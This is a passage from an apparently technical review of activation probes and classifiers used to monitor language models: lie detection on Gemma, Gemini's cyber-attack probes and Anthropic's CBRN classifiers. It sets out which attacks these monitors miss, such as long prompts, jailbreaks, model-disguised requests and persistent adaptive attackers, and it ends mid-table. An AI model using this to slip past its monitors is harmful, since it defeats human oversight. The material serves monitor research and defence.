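In July 2026, Moustafa, Feser and Mai's *Beyond Liars' Bench* tested probes on a larger version of Gemma, Gemma 2 27B, and a harder target, distinguishing lies from honest answers. They trained the probes on either raw activations or 131,072 SAE features from the same layer. The 1,000 training examples contained fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The test sets contained four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC for each, averaged over seven types of probe.

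| What the model lies about | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Its own nature, for example by claiming to be human | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| The right answer to a multiple-choice question, in a harmful context | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.46 | 0.42 |

SAE features outperform raw activations only in the first row, and that lead comes from one probe. The probe's direction is the difference between the average deceptive and average truthful activations, and its AUROC rose from 0.53 with raw activations to 0.63 with SAE features. Without this probe, the SAE average would be slightly lower than the raw average.

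Moustafa and colleagues name the two harmful contexts as the exception because some individual scores improved there. In the last row, for example, one probe's recall rose from 0.20 to 0.36 at a fixed threshold. But its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so the probe flagged more answers without getting better at separating lies from honest answers.

Most of these averages are close to chance. A difference of 0.02 means little when neither representation yields a working detector, and the researchers did no significance tests. They also trained a probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half, which gives a better comparison because it removes the shift between different kinds of lie. On the four sets, this probe's AUROC was 0.92, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.79 with raw activations, and 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.76 with SAE features. The SAE thus preserved most of the useful information but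 did not make it easier to use.

### Possible reasons for Rakuten's result

Goodfire offers four explanations for why its SAE probe did better than those in earlier work. None has had a controlled test.

One possible explanation is that the shift from synthetic to real messages was larger than the shifts in other studies. However, Goodfire had no common scale for comparing this shift with a translation into French or a new jailbreak. A larger shift also does not obviously favour SAEs, since the "living room" feature failed on translated sentences, which were a severe shift for it.

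SAE size is another possible explanation. Goodfire's SAE had eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions, while most earlier work used a ratio of 32. A larger SAE may split one concept into many narrow features, and a probe can miss those that its training examples don't activate. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,000, 131,000 and a million features (ratios from about 5 to nearly 300 for Gemma 2 9B) and found that size made almost no difference. In Goodfire's Japanese-only experiment, an SAE with a ratio of 32 still beat the raw activations. Both results weaken the explanation, but they come from data similar to the training set. Kantamneni and colleagues tested only one SAE size under distribution shift, so the effect Goodfire proposes could still occur under those conditions.

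The task also differed, since Rakuten's detector labels individual tokens, while most of the other studies classified whole texts. Max-pooling therefore cannot explain the detector's success, although it was important for the SAE probes on GPT-4o. To test whether token-level labels favour SAEs, researchers could train both kinds of probe on the same messages, once to label tokens and once to label whole messages. Goodfire does not report such an experiment.

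Goodfire's remaining explanation is that much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. Its comparison between languages cannot show whether this is right, because the SAE and the model also varied. In other work, SAE probes did badly on unfamiliar languages, but Goodfire included Japanese in the text used to train its main SAE and in the labelled messages used to train the probe. An SAE might help with a second language if its training covers that language and hurt if it does not, which would fit all of these results.

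The choice of classifier may also matter, although Goodfire does not list it. Kantamneni and colleagues used only linear probes on SAE features, whereas Goodfire used a random forest. A forest usually tests one number at a time, which suits SAE features better than raw activations, where each number mixes many concepts. Goodfire also tried linear probes and chose the best classifier for each representation, but it did not determine how much of the SAE's advantage came from using a forest.

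### Inspecting what a detector relies on

The best-supported reason to use SAE features in a monitor is that a person can inspect them. A probe can score well on a test by detecting some accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples rather than harm itself. In several experiments, researchers found such false cues by looking at the features that best separated the two classes.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found a spurious correlation in an early version of their harmful-intent data. A feature that separated the classes especially well appeared to respond to question marks. When they checked the prompts, they saw that every harmful one was an instruction, while the harmless set included questions. A probe could therefore have scored well by treating the absence of a question as a sign of harm, and then raised false alarms on ordinary instructions. The team corrected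 this and other formatting differences before the main test. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, without reading through the data. They also point out that the correction made the final comparison less favourable to SAEs, because the plain probe benefited from the cleaned data.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a probing task that involved distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing. One feature achieved an AUROC of 0.82 but mainly responded to full stops and other punctuation. In this dataset, ChatGPT's passages more often ended with a full stop and human ones with a space. In three news-classification tasks, another feature reached an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently by tracking text length.

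A plain probe can also reveal false cues. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ChatGPT probe over more than 2.5 million tokens of general text. The highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation, so the researchers could have found the false cue without an SAE. The advantage of an SAE is that it separates the cues. A plain probe gives one combined score, whereas an SAE probe might show that a detector relies partly on threats and partly on punctuation. Another advantage is that labels and example passages for the features of some open models are already available online.

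The automatic labels are less reliable than the example passages. The label for the punctuation feature described statistical or numerical data. Another feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.99, but its label described the names of researchers. A reviewer who relied only on the labels could overlook a false cue or remove a useful feature.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether removing features that seemed irrelevant to the task would make SAE probes more robust to distribution shift. For three tasks, they took the eight features that best separated the classes, had a language model rank them by how relevant their labels were, and removed the least relevant. Going from eight features to one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks, but pruning did not work on the third. Both gains were small compared with the loss caused by the shift. In the French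 "living room" test, a feature labelled as laboratory equipment ranked last for relevance but performed slightly better than the one labelled as living rooms.

Marks thinks having a person select features is a fairer test of interpretability than having a probe select them automatically. In earlier work, he and his colleagues used human selection to stop a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies from relying on gender. Ordinary retraining would have required labelled examples that separated profession from gender, which they did not have. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it seemed, but still expects the method to help when developers know about a false cue and cannot collect data that isolates it.

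A false cue such as the missing question marks is a property of the data, so researchers can look for it with any model that has an SAE. Smith and colleagues suggest using a model like Gemma 2 to examine a dataset before training a detector on a larger model. The finished detector can then be a plain probe.

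## Cyber-attack requests to Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini models to detect people who want help with cyber attacks. In the underlying research, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the raw activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, without an SAE, and compared them with language models acting as judges. The probes read only the user's prompt, so the provider can intervene before the model writes an answer.

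### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

AI can help companies find and patch weaknesses in their own software, but the same ability helps attackers find weaknesses to exploit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, discusses this problem in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Programmers checking code for flaws, students on security training sites and analysts studying old breaches all use the same vocabulary as attackers. Attack requests also resemble ordinary programming questions, which are far more common.

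Kramár and colleagues built nine test sets to measure different errors separately. Four contain harmless prompts: short everyday requests, very long coding requests, single questions about security, and conversations about security that never turn malicious. Five contain attacks: short requests, very long prompts containing a harmful request, conversations that turn malicious over several turns, requests combined with known jailbreaks, and requests that another model has disguised. The long harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code from public repositories.

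The probes learned from only 3,175 examples, of which 41 were multi-turn attacks and none was long. A prompt of a million tokens produces a million activations, which makes training on such prompts expensive. The team therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The other test sets also differ from the training data. For example, the everyday test prompts come from a different Google product and all concern coding. (*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) applies a related test, in which every result comes from a benchmark absent from the probe's training data.)

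### From token scores to a prompt score

A probe gives every token a score, and a pooling rule combines these into one score for the prompt. If sₜ is the score of token t in a prompt of n tokens, the main rules are:

- **Mean.** The prompt's score is (1/n) Σₜ sₜ.
- **Moving average.** The probe computes mₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁ at each token, starting from m₀ = 0, and takes the highest mₜ. With the study's setting of α = 0.5, each new token counts as much as everything before it.
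- **Attention.** As in the attention probe described earlier, the prompt's score is Σₜ aₜsₜ. The weight aₜ = exp(rₜ) / Σᵤ exp(rᵤ) depends on a learned importance score rₜ.
- **Maximum.** The prompt's score is maxₜ sₜ.
- **Maximum of rolling means.** The probe averages the scores in every window of w neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average: maxₜ (1/w) Σᵤ sᵤ, with u running from t − w + 1 to t. McKenzie and colleagues introduced this rule for activation probes.

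Suppose the alarm threshold is 0 and a 5,000-token prompt contains a ten-token harmful request. The request's tokens each score +6 and the other 4,990 score −2. The mean over the whole prompt is (60 − 9,980) / 5,000 = −1.98, so there is no alarm. The mean over a rolling ten-token window reaches +6 when the window covers the request, which triggers the alarm.

A second prompt of the same length is harmless, but one stray token scores +8 and the rest score −2 each. The maximum is 8, which causes a false alarm. The highest-scoring window contains the stray token and nine others, so its average is (8 − 18) / 10 = −1.0. The table compares the four rules that need no learned importance scores.

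| Pooling rule | Ten harmful tokens at +6 | One stray token at +8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.98, missed | −2.00, correctly passed |
| Moving average | 5.99, caught | 3.00, false alarm |
| Maximum | 6.00, caught | 8.00, false alarm |
| Maximum of rolling means | 6.00, caught | −1.00, correctly passed |

The linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of the long attacks. Probes with maximum pooling missed fewer than 1%, but three versions flagged 8%, 44% and 82% of the harmless long prompts. The moving average missed 2% of the long attacks but flagged 14% of the harmless long prompts and 75% of the harmless security conversations.

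Using the maximum token score causes more false alarms on longer prompts, because every additional token is another chance of a stray high score. If one harmless token in a million triggers an alarm, about 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts will trigger one, compared with about 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. A threshold that works on short prompts can therefore flag far too many harmless long ones.

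Attention pooling gives harmful tokens more weight, which should in principle solve the dilution problem. But the irrelevant tokens also receive some weight, and there may be hundreds of thousands of them. In the earlier three-token example, the important token got 91% of the weight. With 1,000 unimportant neighbours instead of two, it would get about 2%. A probe can compensate by learning larger differences in importance, but training on short prompts does little to encourage this.

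Kramár and colleagues found that the standard attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts. They describe its weakness on long prompts as too many false alarms, which contradicts these results.

The design they selected for further experiments combines attention with rolling windows. A small neural network first transforms each activation. The probe then computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the maximum:

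maxₜ (Σᵤ aᵤsᵤ / Σᵤ aᵤ), with u running from t − 9 to t

The probe has ten sets of learned scores, called heads, which can respond to different signs of an attack. Limiting each average to ten tokens prevents the rest of a long prompt from diluting a harmful passage. A stray token can still cause a false alarm if attention gives it most of the weight. In the example, if the stray token has an importance score of 3 and its neighbours have 0, the window's average rises from −1.0 to 4.9.

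None of these rules requires much computation. Even full attention pooling needs only a running average and a running total of the weights for each head, which the probe updates at every token without storing or revisiting earlier activations.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted error:

E = (50F + 5M + 2S) / 57

F is the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, M is the miss rate on attacks, and S is the false positive rate on harmless security prompts. The same formula gives the overall test score. When several test sets measure the same kind of error, averaging their rates before applying the formula reproduces the published scores.

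The weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic. The team wanted ordinary requests to cause almost no false alarms but was willing to flag a security question occasionally. The weights therefore penalize a rise of one percentage point in F as much as a rise of ten points in M or 25 in S.

Suppose a lower threshold would raise F from 0.5% to 0.7% and reduce M from 12% to 9%. The rise in F adds 50 × 0.2 = 10 to the weighted sum, and the fall in M subtracts 5 × 3 = 15, so the lower threshold is better. If M fell only to 11%, that would subtract just 5, and the original threshold would be better.

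The weights apply to rates, so the number of false alarms that counts as much as one missed attack depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of 1,000,000 prompts are attacks, one percentage point of F is about 10,000 false alarms on ordinary prompts, and ten points of M are ten missed attacks. The formula weights these equally, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If attacks were ten times as common, it would count as much as about 100.

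The team used different data to set the thresholds and to run the final tests, because a real monitor also receives unfamiliar prompts. According to the study's overview of its data, the team set the thresholds using only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. If so, the weight of 2 on security prompts affected only the test score, and the absence of long prompts when setting the thresholds may explain some of the large errors on them.

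The team's earlier version of the formula gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, but the resulting thresholds let too many attacks through. With the earlier weights, the selected probe flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts but missed 17% of short attacks and 70% of disguised ones.

### Results for the probes and the judge

The table compares the selected probe with the linear mean probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge. The probes used the newer weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a direct verdict, so it had no threshold to adjust.

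| | Selected probe | Linear mean probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| Long coding prompts | 1.23% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | 6.71% | 11.41% | 14.09% |
| Security conversations | 11.48% | 8.20% | 19.67% |
| **Miss rate** | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 3.03% | 99.13% | 6.06% |
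| Multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 63.32% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 70.48% | 8.74% |
| Automated red teaming | 42.46% | 47.56% | 20.65% |
| **Weighted test error** | 2.64% | 6.18% | 2.04% |

The linear mean probe looks tolerable on short prompts but is useless on long ones. Its false positive rate on long coding prompts is low only because it flags almost nothing of that length. It also misses most attacks that use known jailbreaks. Dilution could contribute here too, because a jailbreak can surround the harmful request with other text.

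The selected probe and Flash miss the same share of short attacks, but each does better on some other kinds of prompt. The probe raises fewer false alarms about security work and misses fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks. Flash raises fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts and does much better on multi-turn and disguised attacks. The probe's weakness on multi-turn attacks is unsurprising, since it was trained on only 41 examples of them.

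On ordinary short prompts, a difference of 0.4 percentage points in the false-alarm rate is large in practice. Over a million such prompts, the probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms and Flash about 3,000. If the million prompts included 100 attacks, fewer than 2% of the probe's alarms would be real. An operator could hardly block users based on these alarms, but could use them to choose which prompts to examine more closely.

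Flash has the lowest error of any method in Kramár and colleagues' results table, at 2.04%, followed by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.21%. They write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but that probe's error is 2.50%. It is a variant of the selected probe that uses windows in training and a plain maximum afterwards. The results support their more cautious statement that the best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro. Probes also beat the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had an error of 3.71% and missed 55% of the long attacks.

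The ranking depends heavily on how errors are weighted. Under the earlier formula, which counted misses less, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, Pro 0.94% and Flash 1.32%. The standard attention probe tied with Pro under that formula even though it missed 92% of the long attacks, so a single weighted score can hide a failure that would make a monitor unsuitable for some uses.

Some of the differences also rest on few examples. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only 61 harmless security conversations, on which the probe would have raised seven false alarms and Flash twelve. The overall scores have wide error bars, which measure different things for probes and Flash. A probe's error bars show how much its score might change if the team trained another 100 versions with different random starting values and picked the best on validation data. They leave out the uncertainty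 from having a limited number of test prompts, which is what Flash's error bars show.

The selected probe's advantage over weaker probes is more certain. In a simulation that repeatedly resampled the 100 training runs, it beat both linear probes every time and the standard attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. The pooling method also mattered more than luck in training. The gap between the best design and the linear mean probe was over 13 times the typical gain from picking the best of the 100 versions.

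All the language-model judges used the same instruction. The team tried eight other instructions, but none reduced both false positives and misses on short prompts. The team also did not test a fine-tuned text classifier, the kind of filter that matched or beat the SAE probe at Rakuten. The study therefore does not show whether probes on Gemini are better than a small text-only model trained on the same examples.

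### Long training data and automated search

Even a probe with standard attention pooling can detect long attacks from Gemini's activations if it is trained on long prompts. One such probe missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, and its overall error of 2.38% was the lowest of any probe. However, training cost 22 times as much as with short prompts, because the activations did not fit into the accelerators' memory and the team had to keep moving them in and out. The rolling-window design achieved a similar result without this expense.

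The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs. It arrived at a form of maximum pooling on its own. Its final design had an error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's.

That design flagged only 0.1% of ordinary short prompts but missed 11% of known jailbreaks, while the selected probe missed 2.4%. The search trained candidate designs only on short prompts but used some long ones to score them, so this design's good results on long prompts are weaker evidence of generalization than the selected probe's.

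The new pooling rules seem to help mainly when the test data differs from the training data. Kramár and colleagues also tried their probes with Gemma 2 9B on some tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' benchmark, where the test data resembled the training data. Standard attention pooling and the AlphaEvolve design both had a median AUROC of about 0.98, compared with about 0.95 for a simple linear classifier.

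### Deliberate evasion

For the automated red-teaming set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attack requests to hide their purpose. Rewriting can accidentally make a request harmless, and a monitor would then be right to pass it. The team therefore counted an evasion as successful only if the monitor raised no alarm and another model judged the resulting answer harmful. The answer also had to be at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

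The selected probe missed 42% of these prompts and Flash missed 21%. The final design from AlphaEvolve missed 28%, and it had a lower false positive rate than the selected probe on three of the four harmless test sets. Only two probes missed fewer disguised attacks than Flash, and both raised far more false alarms. One, which used maximum pooling, missed 4% but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

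The team also tested whether the attacking model could learn from failed attempts. Over ten turns, it did no better than ten independent first attempts would have. AlphaEvolve then improved the attacker's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. If every request had the same 26% chance, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others, but a monitor that judges each prompt separately still gives limited protection against a persistent attacker.

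Kramár and colleagues accept that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks. They suggest combining probes with measures based on a user's overall behaviour.

### Combining the probe with a judge

The probe and Flash make different mistakes, so a cascade of the two can outperform either one alone. Kramár and colleagues send Flash only the prompts whose probe scores lie between two thresholds.

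Suppose there are six prompts, arranged from the lowest probe score to the highest.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| Judge's verdict | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |

The judge makes one error, on B. The probe also makes at least one error at any single threshold, because the harmful prompt C scores below the harmless prompt D. In a cascade, the probe can pass A and B, flag E and F, and send C and D to the judge. This makes all six verdicts correct, and the judge runs on only two prompts.

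To find good thresholds, the team's procedure starts by sending everything to the judge. It then hands prompts over to the probe from both ends of the ranking. For the k lowest-scoring prompts, the change in error is

L(k) = Σᵢ (loss if the probe passes prompt i − loss if the judge decides)

with i running over those k prompts. A similar sum gives the change for the highest-scoring prompts, which the probe would flag. The loss for each mistake follows the weights in the error formula. At each step, the procedure extends whichever end adds the least error for each judge call it saves. The change may be negative, as with prompt B, where the probe corrects the judge's mistake. The procedure considers groups of prompts as well as single ones, since a mistake on one prompt may be worth accepting if the next few bring a larger improvement.

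This gives the lowest achievable error for each amount of judging. An operator with a fixed budget might have to switch randomly between two pairs of thresholds to use it exactly, but the pair with the lowest overall error never requires switching. Fixed thresholds are also safer, because an attacker facing random ones could resubmit the same prompt until it passed.

Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave the lowest error, below that of either the probe or Flash alone. But the confidence intervals overlap at most points on the curve, so the ranking is uncertain. The team chose this point using the test data, which probably makes the error look slightly lower than it would be on new prompts. An appendix gives the share sent to Flash at the same point as about 3%, without explaining the difference.

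Either way, the cascade saves much computation. The probe alone uses less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model judge. Sending 8% of prompts to the judge takes about a twelfth of the computation needed to judge them all, assuming those sent are of average length. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that outperforms Flash alone with roughly one fiftieth of the computation, which would correspond to sending on about 2% of prompts. Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every level of computation, even though the team did not count what Pro used for written reasoning. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that a cascade preserved most of a judge's performance with little more computation than a probe.

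The study reports the cascade's performance as a single weighted error, without separate miss rates for the nine test sets, so it is unclear how much Flash helps with disguised attacks. The probe performs worst on these attacks, and some may score too low to be passed to Flash. Kramár and colleagues also publish no error rates for the probes that Google runs in production.

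## Weapons-related exchanges with Claude

Anthropic screens conversations with its more capable Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 version of this screening system that combines a probe with a fine-tuned text classifier. The system monitors both the user's prompt and the reply as the model writes it, whereas Google's Gemini probes monitor only the prompt. The study also compares the probe with small fine-tuned text classifiers, which the Gemini study did not do.

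### The text-only version of 2025

The first version used no activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model generated requests and replies for each category, and the team fine-tuned two classifiers on them. One classifier read the user's request, and the other read Claude's reply token by token and could stop it midway.

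The team designed its first prototype for robustness above all else, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations) in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and, in automated tests, cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5%.

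Sharma and colleagues also organised more than 3,000 hours of red teaming, in which paid participants tried to defeat the prototype's safeguards. The low refusal rate was measured on a different system.

### What counts as a successful attack

Red teamers in both studies looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly any question in a domain. Sharma and colleagues argue that these are the most dangerous kind because a person without expertise would need reliable, detailed help with many steps to build a weapon.

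In the 2026 study, each participant received eight CBRN questions. A language model listed the key points in answers from a model without safeguards, and separate language model calls checked how many of these points an attacker's answer contained. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points as the one from the model without safeguards.

Cunningham and colleagues call an attack that gets at least six of the eight answers a "high-risk vulnerability", but the same attack must get all eight to meet their full criterion for a universal jailbreak. Elsewhere, the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, which would include an attack that gets seven answers. The statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on the stricter definition.

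The scoring can also exaggerate what an attacker has gained. In the 2025 red teaming, Sharma and colleagues found that long answers earned points through sheer volume, and they judged many high-scoring answers much less useful than those of an unguarded model.

### Judging the request and the reply together

The same sentence can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. "Use twice as much of the second one" could come from a recipe or from instructions for making a weapon, and a filter that reads only replies cannot distinguish the two. A filter that reads only requests can also fail, because the purpose of an ambiguous request may become clear only when the model starts to answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit the separate filtering of requests and replies in the 2025 design.

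They replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which scores the request and then keeps scoring the reply with the whole conversation as context. They fine-tuned it from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Claude model. Their copy of the two-filter design used Haiku 3.5 only for requests and a smaller model for replies, so the new classifier took about 50% more compute to run.

The team set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. Red teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the old design over 695,000 queries (0.019 per thousand) and two in the exchange classifier over 226,000 (0.009 per thousand). Four attacks on the old design met the full criterion, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimates. One attack on the exchange classifier met it, after 100 hours.

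These results favour the exchange classifier, but the counts are small. At the old design's rate, 226,000 queries would yield about four vulnerabilities on average, but would yield two or fewer about one time in five by chance. The two systems also protected different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that this made much difference.

To reduce computation, the team next built a cascade entirely from text classifiers. A small exchange classifier checked all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a second classifier, which was about three times as large and fine-tuned from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5.

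### Training a probe to score an unfinished reply

The next step was to replace the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe on the protected model's own activations. At each token t, the probe joins the activations from all the layers into one long list, ψₜ, and computes the usual weighted sum plus a constant:

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the probe's compute requirements with a model of 46 layers, each with an activation of 4,096 numbers. The probe has 188,416 weights and uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A text classifier with four billion parameters uses about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

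The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to produce a classification at every token, so the team made two changes to ordinary probe training.

The first was to average the scores of the latest M tokens, with M set to 16:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σₖ zₜ₋ₖ, with k running from 0 to M − 1

A single stray token then has little effect, as with the rolling windows in the Gemini probes. Once Anthropic's probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

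The second change was to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. It gives each position its own weight:

L = Σₜ aₜ · ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), where aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(z̄ᵤ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The term ℓ is the usual classifier penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. With a very large τ, all positions would count almost equally.

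The weighted loss helps, for example, when two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph but only one later turns to weapons and is labeled "harmful". An ordinary loss trains the probe to score the shared paragraph as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, so the probe gives it about a 0.5 probability of being harmful. With the weighted loss, the probe can score the paragraph as harmless in both exchanges and raise its score only when the conversation turns to weapons.

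Suppose an exchange has only three positions, with averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3. The weights are then about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The table shows the loss if the exchange is harmful and if it is harmless.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the weights above |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, a low score for the harmless beginning and a high score for the end are correct. Equal weights would still penalise the probe heavily for the beginning, while the weighted loss is close to zero. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the weighted loss penalises it about three times as heavily as equal weights would. This suits a monitor that stops the reply at the first alarm, since a single confident mistake would cut off a harmless answer.

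The probe cannot avoid the loss by scoring every position low. The weights always add up to 1, so a score of −4 at all three positions of a harmful exchange would give a loss of about 4.0.

### The probe against small text classifiers

For the comparison, the researchers trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. They used about a quarter of the data prepared for the text classifiers because more data did not help. As labels, they used probabilities from a text classifier fine-tuned from the same model, though the original yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

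The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which red teamers tried to obtain CBRN information. None of these red teamers had contributed to the training data. The team set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer without triggering an alarm.

At this equal refusal rate, the probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller of the two text classifiers in the cascade and almost matched the larger one. The probe's attack success rate was about 1.4%, which differs from its miss rate because attempts that the model itself refused also count as failed attacks. The measure also somewhat overstates how well all the classifiers perform, because an alarm at any point counts as a successful defence, even if the user has already received part of a harmful answer.

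The ablations, in which the team removed or altered one part of the design at a time, support each of the main choices:

- Probes that used fewer layers did consistently worse than the probe that used all of them.
- A probe with neither averaging nor the weighted loss had the highest attack success rate. Either change alone improved it, and the two together worked best.
- An averaging window of around 16 tokens gave the best results, and much shorter or longer windows did worse.
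- The weighted loss beat two alternatives from the 2025 study, which are based on the highest probability that the classifier has given so far in the exchange.

The simpler of the two alternatives to the weighted loss uses the highest probability so far as the verdict at each token, which matches what happens when an alarm stops the reply. But training then adjusts the classifier only through the highest-scoring token, which can make learning unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore used the other alternative to train their text classifier for replies. They started with each token's own probability and gradually shifted to the highest so far. The weighted loss instead spreads the adjustment over all the high-scoring tokens.

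The probe's one clear weakness was that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. WildChat consists of general conversations, so two classifiers with the same refusal rate there can flag requests from chemists and biologists at quite different rates. The test exchanges were at most 20,000 tokens long. Google's researchers found that a moving average raised many false alarms on much longer prompts, and this test cannot show whether Anthropic's training method avoids that problem.

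### Why the two work better together

The team also combined pairs of classifiers by taking a weighted average of their scores. The probe and the larger text classifier together did substantially better than either alone. Combining the two text classifiers improved results only modestly, although it took more compute.

Averaging two classifiers' scores helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose a score above zero triggers an alarm. The probe gives one attack −1 and the text classifier gives it +3. For another attack, the scores are reversed. Each classifier alone misses one attack, but both attacks average +1, so the pair catches both. If both classifiers gave an attack −1, the average would also be −1 and the pair would miss it.

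Cunningham and colleagues tested this explanation with the Spearman correlation, which compares how two classifiers rank the same attempts. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the probe and the larger text classifier was lower than the correlation between the two text classifiers. Noise in one classifier's scores could also lower the correlation, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because pairing the probe with the larger text classifier gave a lower attack success rate at the same refusal rate.

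The team chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. Equal weights worked nearly as well when combining the probe with the larger text classifier, so this probably matters little.

The source of the extra information is less clear. The probe uses Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers derive from Haiku 4.5 and a smaller internal model. They may make different mistakes partly because their underlying models differ, and a text classifier based on Sonnet 4 might also have complemented the Haiku classifier. But that classifier would have needed far more compute than the probe, so the practical argument for combining the probe with a text classifier holds either way.

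### The complete system

The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses a probe on that model's activations. The probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 evaluates the exchange as well, and the system decides on the combined score:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(text classifier)

In Gemini's cascade, the judge alone decides the doubtful cases. Here the probe still carries slightly more than half the weight in the decision after the second stage has run. This cascade also has only one threshold, so the probe can pass an exchange by itself but cannot block one without the text classifier.

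From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor records verdicts without acting on them. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries, harmful or not, that the system would refuse. This makes it close to an upper limit on the false positive rate, since even if every refusal were a mistake, the system would wrongly refuse only about one harmless query in 2,000. The figure is not enough to calculate the system's precision, and the study gives no recall for real traffic.

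Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. No attack obtained all eight answers at half the unguarded model's level of detail, so none met the full criterion.

The earlier cascade of two text classifiers is a reason for caution about this result. No participant in its bounty programme met the full criterion either, but expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty results depend on the participants' time, tools and rewards, so people with better tools may find jailbreaks that the participants missed.

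### Which change produced which gain

The probe was one of several changes Anthropic made between the 2025 design and the final system. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The first row of the table is their own implementation of the 2025 design, with its compute use set to 100.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic |
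|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
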